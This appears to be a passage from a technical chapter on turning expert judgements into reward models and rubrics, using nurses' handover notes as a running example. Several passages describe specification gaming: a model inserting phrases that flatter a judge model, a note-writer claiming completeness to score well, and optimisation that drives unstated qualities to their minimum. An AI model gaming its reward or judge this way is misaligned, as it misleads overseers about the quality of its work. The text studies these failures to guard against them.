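Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. They gave it pairs of answers that differed only in hedging, for example, and averaged the differences in its internal activity. The average gave a direction that represents hedging, and they removed the part of the activity along that direction before the reward model calculated its score. The method worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer. It didn't work well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models, which seem harder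 to separate from the other things the reward model represents.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's reliance on one cue can make another cue more important, because reward models usually rely on several correlated cues. It also cites evidence that balancing the training data for length lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on questions where people want a longer answer.

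Some of the fault lies with the reward models, not with the people who made the choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as length and formatting correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. So the reward models had learned a preference that the people, on average, didn't have.

In medicine, though, experts may choose answers that they consider no safer or more accurate than the alternatives. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons of AI answers by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians tended to choose longer answers. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers on safety and accuracy. In 46% of these, the chosen answer scored no higher on safety than the rejected one, and in 39% it scored no higher on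 accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the choices than safety and accuracy did.

Clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study chose the less safe answer only 4% of the time and the less accurate one 2% of the time. Most of the 46% were therefore ties, where both answers were equally safe and the clinician had to choose on other grounds. These figures support a milder conclusion than the study's own, which is that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Clarity and completeness aren't necessarily superficial either, since an incomplete answer can be dangerous. The votes are harder to use for training because they don't record whether a clinician chose an answer for its safety or its layout. A reward model trained on them would learn from thousands of preferences about presentation mixed in with those about safety.

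How developers build the pairs can make this worse. Because experts' time is expensive, some medical projects skip the comparison and treat an expert-written reference answer as better than the model's own. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, found that models trained this way copied the short, structured style of the references without becoming more accurate. They got better at telling the preferred answer from the other one because they could do so by style alone. The medical difference was often only a word or two, such as which side of the body was affected. The study's remedy was to compare answers the model itself had written, which are similar in style. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't pair nurses' notes with the model's and automatically count the nurses' as better.

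### Choosing which pairs to show

Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so it helps to choose the pairs carefully. Suppose the hospital is unsure whether the first or the third version of the reward model in the table is right. Another comparison of A and C can't help, because both versions predict that 80% of nurses will choose A. But they make nearly opposite predictions about A and D. If the two versions are initially equally likely, one nurse's choice between A and D provides about 0.6 bits of information about which is right.

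*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses this principle, picking the pair whose answer should reveal most about the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) picks pairs with nearly equal scores, on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous. The two rules often pick the same pair, but not always. If the notes really are equally good and the reward model already scores them equally, the nurse's answer is random and the hospital learns almost nothing from it.

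The results are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that choosing pairs this way produced significantly stronger reward models than fixed rules did. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tested selection by uncertainty on modern language models, found little advantage over picking pairs at random. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this did worse than random choice. One likely reason is that reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If they all reward length, they won't disagree about note D, so nobody will ask the nurses about it.

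Choosing pairs as the results come in also has a statistical drawback. Kinnear and colleagues report that it inflates the usual estimate of reliability, and many researchers avoid it for that reason. A cautious hospital could pick some pairs for how much they would reveal, add some that separate cues it already suspects influence the experts, and keep a random sample for measuring accuracy.

### When the overseer cannot tell

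Some pairs have no clear winner, and a nurse who has to pick one will guess or go by something easy to see, such as length. Christiano and colleagues let people say instead that two clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each in training, or that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

Zhao and colleagues allowed ties too, and one of their methods uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula with a third outcome:

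P(tie) = ν·√(e^r_A · e^r_B) / (e^r_A + e^r_B + ν·√(e^r_A · e^r_B))

Here ν (nu) describes how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1 and A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, nurses should choose A 57% of the time, B 14% of the time, and neither 29% of the time. A is still four times as likely as B to be chosen. But people differ in how often they call ties. One painting expert never did, while another did for about a quarter of the pairs. The experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the other experts.

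The distinction between "equal" and "can't tell" matters most when the overseer lacks the facts. Suppose a nurse from another ward compares A and D without the patient's chart. One note says the heart rate is up, the other says the patient is recovering as expected, and as far as she knows both could be true. If she marks them as equal, the reward model learns that false reassurance is as good as an accurate warning. If she picks the one that reads better, it may learn to prefer the false reassurance. Marking "can't tell" at least keeps her guess out of the training data.

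But leaving out every such pair gives the reward model no training data on the notes that are hardest to judge, and it will still score them. The hospital should set those pairs aside for someone who can check the chart, or wait until morning, when the patient's condition may show which note was right.

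## Deriving written criteria from choices and comments

A reward model trained on the nurses' choices gives the hospital scores without reasons. A language model can also read those choices and write criteria that would explain them, producing a rubric the hospital can read and correct.

### Proposing and testing criteria

Most of these methods repeat the same few steps. A language model reads some cases that people have judged and proposes criteria that might explain the verdicts. A judge model applies each criterion to many more cases, and the criteria that match the verdicts are kept. The language model then studies the cases that the remaining criteria get wrong, revises the list and tries again. The last step is to test the list on judgements that were not used to write it.

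*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applied this idea to pairwise comparisons. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and train a model to follow them. The inverse method starts with the choices and looks for principles that would reproduce them. The original method proposed principles, merged similar ones, and dropped those that failed a test, but it didn't try to repair a principle that nearly worked.

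Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) added ways to repair the criteria in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They track each criterion's coverage (the share of pairs it applies to) and accuracy (the share of those pairs in which it favours the answer that people chose). In one of their set-ups, they drop a criterion if its coverage is below 4% or its accuracy is below 55%. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, they show a model some of the criterion's successes and failures and ask for a better version.

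Suppose the hospital has 150 pairs of notes with the nurses' choices, and sets 50 aside for the final test. A model reads a few of the other 100 pairs and proposes six criteria. A judge model then decides which note, if either, each criterion favours in each of the 100 pairs. A criterion applies to a pair only if it favours one note over the other. The numbers are invented.

| Proposed criterion | Pairs it applies to | Matches the nurses' choice | Result |
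|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to watch for | 60 | 51 (85%) | Keep |
| Leaves out visitors | 20 | 15 (75%) | Keep |
| Gives measurements | 50 | 35 (70%) | Keep |
| Is shorter | 90 | 54 (60%) | Rewrite |
| Sounds confident | 40 | 18 (45%) | Drop |
| Mentions a new drug allergy | 3 | 3 (100%) | Drop |

In the pairs where "is shorter" failed, the longer note usually had a warning, so the model changes the criterion to "if both notes say what to watch for, prefer the shorter one". The new version applies to 30 pairs and matches the nurses' choice in 24 of them (80%), so it stays.

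The model then looks at the pairs that the whole list still gets wrong. In several of them, the nurses rejected a note like "Heart rate 108. No concerns", which the criterion "gives measurements" had favoured. The next round therefore starts with the proposed criterion "gives measurements that support what it says about the patient", which is close to the one the interviewer found by asking about note D.

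The coverage rule dropped the drug allergy criterion because it came up in only three pairs, even though it was right in all three. This is a weakness of the rule, because many dangerous omissions are rare. A nurse should look through the rare criteria before the hospital discards them.

The final test matters because a model can propose hundreds of criteria, and some will fit by luck, as in the repertory grid. Clifford and colleagues generated 400 candidates per dataset when they ran the original method. If 400 useless criteria each applied to 20 pairs, about eight would do as well as "leaves out visitors". When Clifford and colleagues predicted each choice by a majority vote of the criteria from the original method, they matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the criteria, but only 60.7% of new ones.

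### Combining the criteria

Criteria can conflict, and a list of them doesn't determine which should prevail. Suppose one note includes what to watch for, while the other gives measurements and leaves out the visitors. A majority vote of the criteria favours the second note, two to one, but the first note wins if the rule is to follow only the most accurate criterion, which here is whether the note includes what to watch for.

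Clifford and colleagues compared rules like these with a language model that was given the whole list of criteria and chose directly. With the original method's criteria, the language model matched 64.5% of new choices, about four points more than the majority vote, and the two made the same choice on only 73% of pairs. With the repaired criteria, the language model matched 65.5% and the majority vote 64.6%, and they made the same choice on 78% of pairs.

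Repairing the criteria therefore barely helped the language model but nearly closed the gap. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the model had been using its preferences to make up for vague criteria. A hospital can look for the same problem by applying its rubric with both a judge model and a simple count of the criteria. If the two often disagree, the model may be relying on something that isn't in the rubric.

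Different models also apply the same wording differently. When two models both marked a criterion as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, while a single model run twice agreed with itself about 80% of the time. The hospital should therefore retest its rubric whenever it changes the judge model. All these figures come from public datasets of people comparing chatbot answers, so they may not hold for specialists who share a standard.

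### Finding features in the data

A language model asked to propose criteria may miss some. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead start by finding how the answers in each pair differ. They convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. Because so few are active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.

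A language model names each feature after reading five pairs of answers in which that feature is strong, and another model checks the name on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much more often an answer with the feature is chosen, controlling for length.

The steps before the regression don't use anyone's verdicts, so the hospital could do them before asking for a nurse's time. If the analysis found that paired notes hardly ever differed in whether they included what to watch for, no number of choices would show that the nurses cared about it, and the hospital would need different pairs.

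The method can also uncover preferences a developer doesn't want. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often voted for toxic answers instead. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, a model trained on the data scored 37% better on safety and no worse overall.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that some people wrote for their choices. The written reason matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is moderate evidence that the features mean something to people, since a third of the reasons matched features unrelated to the pair. Measured by improvement over guessing, the features predict choices about two thirds as well as a reward model does. The researchers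 say they can't be sure that any feature causes a choice.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into the reward model itself. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and tends to be active in answers that people prefer. A hospital could check this kind of reward model for a feature that responds to a confident tone.

### Learning from comments

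A developer can learn more from a margin comment than from a choice, because the comment identifies a passage and explains what is wrong with it. Many workplaces already have years of such comments on file. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses them to write a rubric.

Yoshida and colleagues have a language model draft a rubric from a set of comments. Each criterion describes when to comment, what to say, how the criterion differs from similar ones, and what a typical comment looks like. Another model then sees a passage that a reviewer marked and uses the rubric to predict the comment. A judge compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any mismatch. The predicting model also lists the criteria it used, so the next draft can fix the one that caused the mistake. The researchers repeat this ten times and keep the version that does best on a separate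 set of comments.

For example, a nurse marks the phrase "no concerns" in note D and writes "where's her pulse?" A model using a draft rubric that only tells reviewers to correct false statements might predict the comment "This is wrong". The mismatch shows that the nurse was asking for evidence, so the model adds a criterion about unsupported reassurance.

On nine tasks, predicted comments scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined one. Only two of the tasks used comments written by real reviewers. On those, the refined rubric raised the score from 3.00 without a rubric to 3.42 for research proposals, and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. On the other seven, where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, the average gain was about 2.4 points. Those seven tasks certainly had a rubric to recover, but real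 reviewers may not follow one so closely.

For six of the invented tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubric with the original rubric on which the comments were based. A judge model scored the learned rubric out of 10 for recall (how much of the original it covers) and precision (how well it avoids inappropriate criteria). The table shows how refinement changed the scores.

| Field | Recall | Precision | Combined |
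|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +3.80 | −0.16 | +2.69 |
| Chemistry | +0.84 | +1.04 | +0.99 |
| Materials | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.87 |
| Biology | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Education | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.46 |
| Cybersecurity | +0.08 | −1.06 | −0.60 |

Refinement improved the combined score in four of the six fields and reduced precision in four. It tends to add criteria, some of which don't belong. A nurse could probably delete a bad criterion more easily than she could think of a missing one, so the additions may be worth the lower precision for the hospital, provided that someone removes the bad ones.

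Comments may also overlook omissions, such as a warning that should have been included, because reviewers can only mark words that are there. Other comments concern things that wouldn't change the reviewer's verdict. A nurse might correct the spelling in every note and still accept them all, so a rubric that perfectly predicted her comments would include many spelling rules that don't affect which notes she accepts.

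### Reconstructing the reasoning behind a label

Often the hospital will have only a verdict or a score, without the reasoning behind it. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to supply that reasoning. They ask a language model to judge the same item 16 times, thinking step by step, and keep the first reasoning that leads to the human's rating. They did this for ratings of stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. Some of the raters were experts, such as professional translators, and others were crowd workers.

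A small model trained on the reasoning agreed better with human ratings, with average Kendall's tau rising from 0.20 to 0.28. Training on the ratings alone left it at 0.19. A language model also summarised the reasoning into clearer written instructions for raters. With these instructions, four leading models' average agreement with people rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and the models agreed more closely with one another.

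Matching a human's rating is weak evidence that a model reasoned as the rater did. On a five-point scale, a model that guessed at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 tries. Even a model that reasons sensibly may reach the same verdict as a nurse for a different reason, for example by rejecting note D because it is too long.

But the reasoning can be useful even if no nurse thought that way. Suppose the model checks a note's measurements in half its attempts and reaches the nurses' verdict in 80% of those. In the other half it judges by tone and reaches their verdict 30% of the time. If only the attempts that reach the nurses' verdict are kept, about 73% of the remaining reasoning will be about measurements. The filter favours ways of judging that tend to agree with the nurses, which is what a judge model needs. It can't show why a particular nurse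 rejected a particular note, so the hospital shouldn't quote the reasoning as hers.

The method also doesn't always work. For one measure, how engaging a story is, the small model's agreement with people fell from 0.28 to 0.05 after training. Zhang and colleagues suspect there were too few good examples.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric can become outdated while a model trains on it, because the model finds ways to score well that nobody foresaw. One known trick is to include a sentence like "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a judge model to rate the advice as relevant. A note-writing model might similarly learn to begin its notes with "This note covers everything the night shift needs to know".

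Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, update the rubric during training. For each question, they take eight answers from the current model and eight from a comparison model, either the original model or the version from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into weighted criteria, merges duplicates, and adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the next training step.

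People, including scientists and mathematicians for the technical questions, wrote the starting rubrics. But no expert chose between the answers, and o3-mini determined which differences mattered. The method therefore extends a rubric without eliciting anything further from the experts.

The table compares training on the fixed, human-written rubrics with training on rubrics that grew, using the previous step's model for comparison.

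| Test | Fixed rubric | Growing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Experts' rubrics on unseen technical questions | 39.2% | 41.5% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 36.2% | 38.1% |

Adjusting for length shrinks the largest gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may come from longer answers. But comparing pairs worked better than giving o3-mini one answer at a time, which won 48.1% on AlpacaEval before the adjustment. Language models, like nurses, seem to describe how two things differ more easily than what is good about one.

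The new criteria were often about showing reproducible steps, being practical, organising the answer clearly, supporting claims with evidence, and not gaming the rubric. These are sensible but general, and a capable model could have suggested most of them without seeing any expert's work. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training signal can't exceed an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers that limit only if they belong to the true standard, and a comparison by o3-mini doesn't guarantee that the nurses would agree with the new criteria.

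### Asking the expert to confirm

A criterion can predict the nurses' verdicts without being a reason for any of them. "Leaves out visitors" matched their choices 75% of the time, but perhaps the model that drafts the notes mentions visitors mainly when it has little to say about the patient, and the nurses reject those notes for being empty. Testing the criterion on more pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, just as it wouldn't reveal that a reward model is relying on length. A model trained to satisfy the criterion would leave out visitors but write notes that were just as empty.

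One remedy is to show a nurse each proposed criterion and ask whether it is a reason for her choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested something similar in *From Weights to Words*, with about 900 people recruited online. Half judged moral dilemmas and the rest chose films to watch. A language model had proposed ten dimensions for each task, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. After each of 20 choices, some people saw three preferences that the system had inferred and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust the strength of each preference on a five-level scale.

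The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of people's other choices, in percentage points.

| Type of feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adjust the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their preferences that used their feedback. With films, they clearly preferred the summary they had edited by keeping or removing preferences, but editing it didn't make the predictions more accurate. So an expert's approval of a list of criteria is poor evidence that the list predicts her judgements.

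The participants gave their own opinions about everyday subjects, and nobody has shown whether nurses would do better or worse. But other evidence also suggests caution. Many people in Wu's experiment didn't object when asked to explain a choice they hadn't made. The nurse who scored eight notes would probably have rejected the correct reason, "is shorter", because she gave length only 5 of her 100 points.

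Combining her answer with a minimal pair is therefore safer. The hospital adds a sentence about a visitor to a good note, or removes one from an uninformative note, and sees whether her verdict changes.

| Her answer | Her verdict changes | Her verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's a reason" | Add the criterion | Ask whether she thinks it ought to matter |
| "No, it isn't" | Decide whether the preference is a bias or a standard she hadn't noticed | Drop the criterion |

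"Leaves out visitors" would probably go in the bottom right, and "is shorter" in the bottom left. The night nurses should help decide about length.

The hospital should also include, without telling her, a few plausible criteria that it knows have no effect on her verdicts. If she accepts those too, her approval of the others is weak evidence that she uses them.

### Turning a criterion into comparisons

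Once the hospital has a criterion it trusts, it may want pairs of notes that teach that criterion to a model. A choice between two ordinary notes doesn't show which difference to reward, so *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the criterion and builds the pairs around it.

A language model invents situations in which the criterion might matter, and several models write 20 responses to each. One judge scores how well each response meets the criterion. Another scores its overall quality without knowing the criterion. Wang and colleagues keep a situation only if responses that meet the criterion score between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations higher in overall quality. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion doesn't matter there, and a larger one may mean that the bad responses are too obviously bad to be informative.

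They then calculate an attribution ratio for each pair:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap

The criterion gap is the difference between the first judge's scores for the two responses, and the overall gap is the difference between the second judge's scores. Wang and colleagues drop pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and rank the rest by the ratio times the overall gap. Here are invented scores for the criterion "says what to watch for". Note E has a vague warning and is about the wrong patient.

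| Pair | Criterion gap | Overall gap | Ratio | Ratio × overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A and E | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | Dropped |

The ratio correctly removes the pair with E, whose main fault has nothing to do with warnings. But it ranks A and D above A and C, although only A and C isolate the warning. D also contains a falsehood, which widens the overall gap, but the ratio doesn't reveal the falsehood because the criterion gap is still larger. Wang and colleagues also set an upper limit on the overall gap, which might exclude some pairs like A and D.

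An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 of these pairs scored 74.5 on a creative-writing test, against 59.0 for the same model trained on 35,000 pairs that people had judged. It also did slightly better at following instructions. Another set of 6,000 pairs, built from Chinese statutes without anyone choosing between responses, raised its score on a test of legal practice from 41.3 to 47.9. Each result comes from a single training run.

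This approach suits law because the standards are already in writing and a general model can probably interpret them. The nurses' standards are less familiar, and both judges in these experiments were the same general model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions. If that model tended to score fluent, reassuring notes highly, it would give D a high overall score. The method would then discard the situations in which the nurses' criterion conflicted with the model's overall scores, which are the situations the hospital most needs. To avoid this, nurses would have to give the overall scores themselves, at least for a sample of the notes.

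## Written criteria and learned preferences compared

The hospital can now predict its nurses' verdicts with either a judge model that applies a rubric or a reward model trained on the nurses' choices. If the reward model predicts new verdicts better, the difference is an estimate of how much of the standard the rubric leaves out. Spangher and colleagues measured this difference in seven fields.

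### Three predictors of the same judgements

They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, and organised them into 42 tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from decisions that people had already made. Some were verdicts by gatekeepers, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others were selections by experts, such as an editor's choice of stories for a homepage, or votes by a community, such as upvotes on a story forum. About 16 million of the judgements are individual records, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

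For each task, Spangher and colleagues tried to build three predictors:

- **Programs** check features that need no interpretation. For the hospital, a program could check whether a note contains a heart rate.
- **Programs plus written criteria** also include criteria that a judge model scores, such as whether a note says what to watch for. A small model learns how to combine the scores.
- **The full model** is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the judgements. It can also see the scores on the criteria, and can pick up anything else in the text that predicts the verdict.

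They compare the predictors by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random text that people chose than to a random text they didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

The *articulability gap* is the full model's AUC minus that of the programs and written criteria. To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues also calculate how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria achieve:

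articulated share = (AUC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

One task was to predict which stories on a writing forum got many upvotes. The criteria included "no stumbles read aloud" and "deliberate contrasts of image and tone". Predictions based on these criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the full model. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is therefore 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%.

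### Results by field and by judge

The main results use only the 28 of 42 tasks that have a full model. The articulated share was typically at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more, as this selection shows.

| What people chose | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
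|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories for a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Accepted answers to programming questions | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Upvoted jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Upvoted answers to mathematics questions | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Papers for a spotlight or talk | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
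| Highly cited papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvoted stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers had expected, as they had thought it would be among the hardest fields. Programs alone achieved about half of the full model's advantage over guessing for upvoted jokes, but typically only about 30% across the humour tasks. Adding written criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal, typically raised the share across those tasks to about 85%.

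The gap also varied with who did the judging. The median was 0.022 for experts' selections, 0.044 for gatekeepers' verdicts and 0.047 for community votes. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people contributed to each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a community. The relationship is fairly weak, though, because the features of the judging process they examined explain only about 15% of the differences between tasks. The pattern is mildly encouraging for the hospital, where a few senior nurses set the standard.

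The articulated share is relative to what one model learned, so criteria with a high share can still leave out most of a standard. On one list of the year's best very short stories, the criteria did as well as the full model, but both had an AUC of only about 0.6. In predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the criteria had an AUC of 0.668 and the full model 0.777. In a larger sample, the averaged recommendations of half of each paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881. If the share were measured against those reviewers instead of the full model, it would fall from 61% to about 44%.

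### Whether the gap is real

The criteria might have done worse only because the search for them was incomplete. Spangher and colleagues ran several algorithms for discovering criteria and estimated what further searching could add. They adapted *capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't yet caught. If most of the criteria proposed in the last round had already been found, few are likely to be missing.

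For story upvotes, 36.7% of the last round's proposals were new, and the search had raised the AUC by 0.015. The researchers assume that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. If so, the missing criteria should add at most 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the criteria's AUC to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

They tested this limit by stopping earlier searches partway and checking whether later gains stayed below it. The main text reports that the limit held at all 30 stopping points, but the appendix lists only 18 clear successes. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round on the limit held in 13 of 16 cases. For four tasks, including choosing papers for a spotlight, the limit is so high that the missing criteria could close the gap completely.

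The full model might instead have learned accidental cues. Spangher and colleagues looked for features that predicted a verdict but had little to do with quality, such as the time of a post. They then compared texts that shared the feature, deleted it from the text, or statistically subtracted its effect from the scores. For story upvotes, subtracting the effects of 70 such features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's AUC.

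But the full model stayed above the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks where the researchers ran this test. They argue that the test is too strict because it also removes real quality. For example, a story may be long because the writer had more to say, so subtracting the effect of length hides something readers value. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the test can't distinguish a standard from a side effect in the other ten tasks.

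Timing is a particular problem for the story forum. Posting time and order predicted upvotes at 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Among stories posted at a similar point in a discussion, the gap was about 30% smaller. The 57% figure therefore illustrates the formula well, but it probably understates how much of the readers' taste the criteria captured.

### What the criteria missed

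Two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the written criteria. In 62% of the texts, they found a quality in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they found a quality that depended on other texts, such as a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further, and an answer like "write clearly" is as unspecific as "gives me the picture".

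In another test, a judge model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it got. The researchers then trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all 76,867 training stories, this model scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full text, so the descriptions preserved 77% of the full-text model's advantage over the written criteria.

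This suggests that much of the gap can be put into words. The judge model could describe what mattered in each story, but nobody had a general rule for which combinations readers liked. The hospital may find the same with its notes. Anyone can describe note D as calm, fluent and free of numbers, but it is harder to state in advance how calm a note can be for every patient and every set of measurements. If the hospital does find this, a specification may capture more when it includes many judged examples along with its criteria.

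A judge model may also recognise qualities that its criteria don't describe, so a low score for the criteria doesn't always mean that the model can't recognise good work. When asked without any criteria whether a paper would be highly cited, a model scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria and 0.888 for the full model. However, it may have memorised some of the papers, and the same approach did worse than the criteria on stories.

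### Choosing between candidates

A gap matters most when a developer uses the predictor to choose something. Spangher and colleagues took pairs of papers in which only one was highly cited. Where the two predictors disagreed, the full model picked the highly cited paper 4.4 times as often as the predictor based on the criteria did (12,565 pairs against 2,852).

That ratio restates the difference in AUC rather than adding new evidence, because the pairs came from the whole set of papers. A fairer test compares texts that competed with each other, such as stories written for the same prompt. The full model's top-ranked story had been upvoted for 73% of prompts, the criteria's for 67%, and a randomly picked story for 54%. Where the two top-ranked stories differed and only one had been upvoted, the full model was right 101 times and the criteria 69 times, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio was 1.4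 for accepted answers to mathematics questions and 1 for proposed changes to software.

If the hospital had both a rubric and a reward model, it could show nurses the pairs of notes that the two rank differently. When the nurses agree with the reward model, the elicitor has a contrasting case that may reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. When they agree with the rubric, the reward model has probably learned an accidental cue.

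### Optimising what someone has written down

Training a model with a predictor is a stronger use of it than choosing among existing texts, because the model can produce texts that nobody would otherwise have written. Spangher and colleagues argue that training on stated criteria makes a model lose the qualities that people value but haven't stated.

To look for this, they had language models write stories, jokes and answers to mathematics questions, and mixed these with human-written ones. Each predictor then ranked all the candidates for a prompt. The candidate that the full model ranked highest landed on average at the 71st percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the one that the criteria ranked highest landed at the 69th percentile of the full model's. The difference is tiny but in the predicted direction, except on the mathematics questions, where it was reversed. The main text gives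 the two figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the effect look much larger.

Nobody rated these candidates, so the test compares the predictors only with each other. The researchers also did not train a model by reinforcement learning on either predictor. The experiment therefore gives little support to the argument, which rests mainly on theory.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when a system maximises an incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about several qualities and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent the system from raising all of them indefinitely. The objective includes only some of these qualities, and the system keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

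As long as an omitted quality is above its lowest possible level, the system can get a higher score by lowering that quality slightly and using the freed resources to raise a quality in its objective. So if the process settles anywhere, every omitted quality must be at its minimum.

This example about handover notes uses the resource limit from an example in the paper. A note has four equally important qualities, each scored from 0 up, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The rubric mentions only two of these qualities.

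| | Two qualities in the rubric | Two omitted qualities | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced note | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Note that maximises the rubric | 7.1 and 7.1 | 0 and 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rubric score rises by 41%, while the note loses 29% of its true value.

The loss in this example is limited because no quality can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the loss can be as large as you like. It requires that an omitted quality can get bad enough and, roughly, that pushing any quality too far eventually makes the result impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, choosing the stated qualities carefully doesn't help as long as at least one is missing. The true value may rise at first, so early results can be misleading.

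How far this applies to the hospital depends on whether the qualities of a note compete. A nurse with under a minute to read can't take in both every measurement and a clear warning, so those two compete, but a note can be respectful without being longer. Training also stops long before a model reaches the maximum score.

The paper proves that two remedies can work. The first is to stop the system from changing the qualities that its objective omits. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which is a crude attempt at this because nobody can list everything that should stay the same. The second is to update the objective as the system changes, so that it always includes the qualities people care about most at that point. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes only a little between updates. Rezaei and colleagues' growing rubric is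 a practical version, though a language model chose the additions.

The theorem does not show that reward models are safe, since they can have omissions too. A reward model trained on pairs that never differ in some quality won't learn to reward that quality.

### Would skilled elicitation do better?

Spangher and colleagues took some of their criteria from a collection of 53,413 found in published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and language models proposed the rest. None of the criteria came from interviews, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. Its figures therefore describe what an automatic search recovers, and a skilled interviewer might recover more or less.

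Interviews are likely to reveal more than an automatic search, which can find only criteria that explain the verdicts in its data. An interviewer can also ask about a patient who was actually fine, or a note that nobody has written yet. The neonatal nurses whom Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed described signs of sepsis that weren't in the literature.

But experts' explanations can be wrong, and Lin and colleagues' model usually matched an expert less well after they added that expert's criteria. An automatic search checks every criterion against real verdicts. The hospital can check criteria from interviews the same way, so it can use both methods.

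The figures may also be too low even for an automatic search. Rewriting the instructions for the 24 strongest peer-review criteria to suit the judge model raised the AUC from 0.642 to 0.694. That would raise the articulated share for paper acceptance from 61% to 70% without adding any criteria. The same change barely helped on stories.

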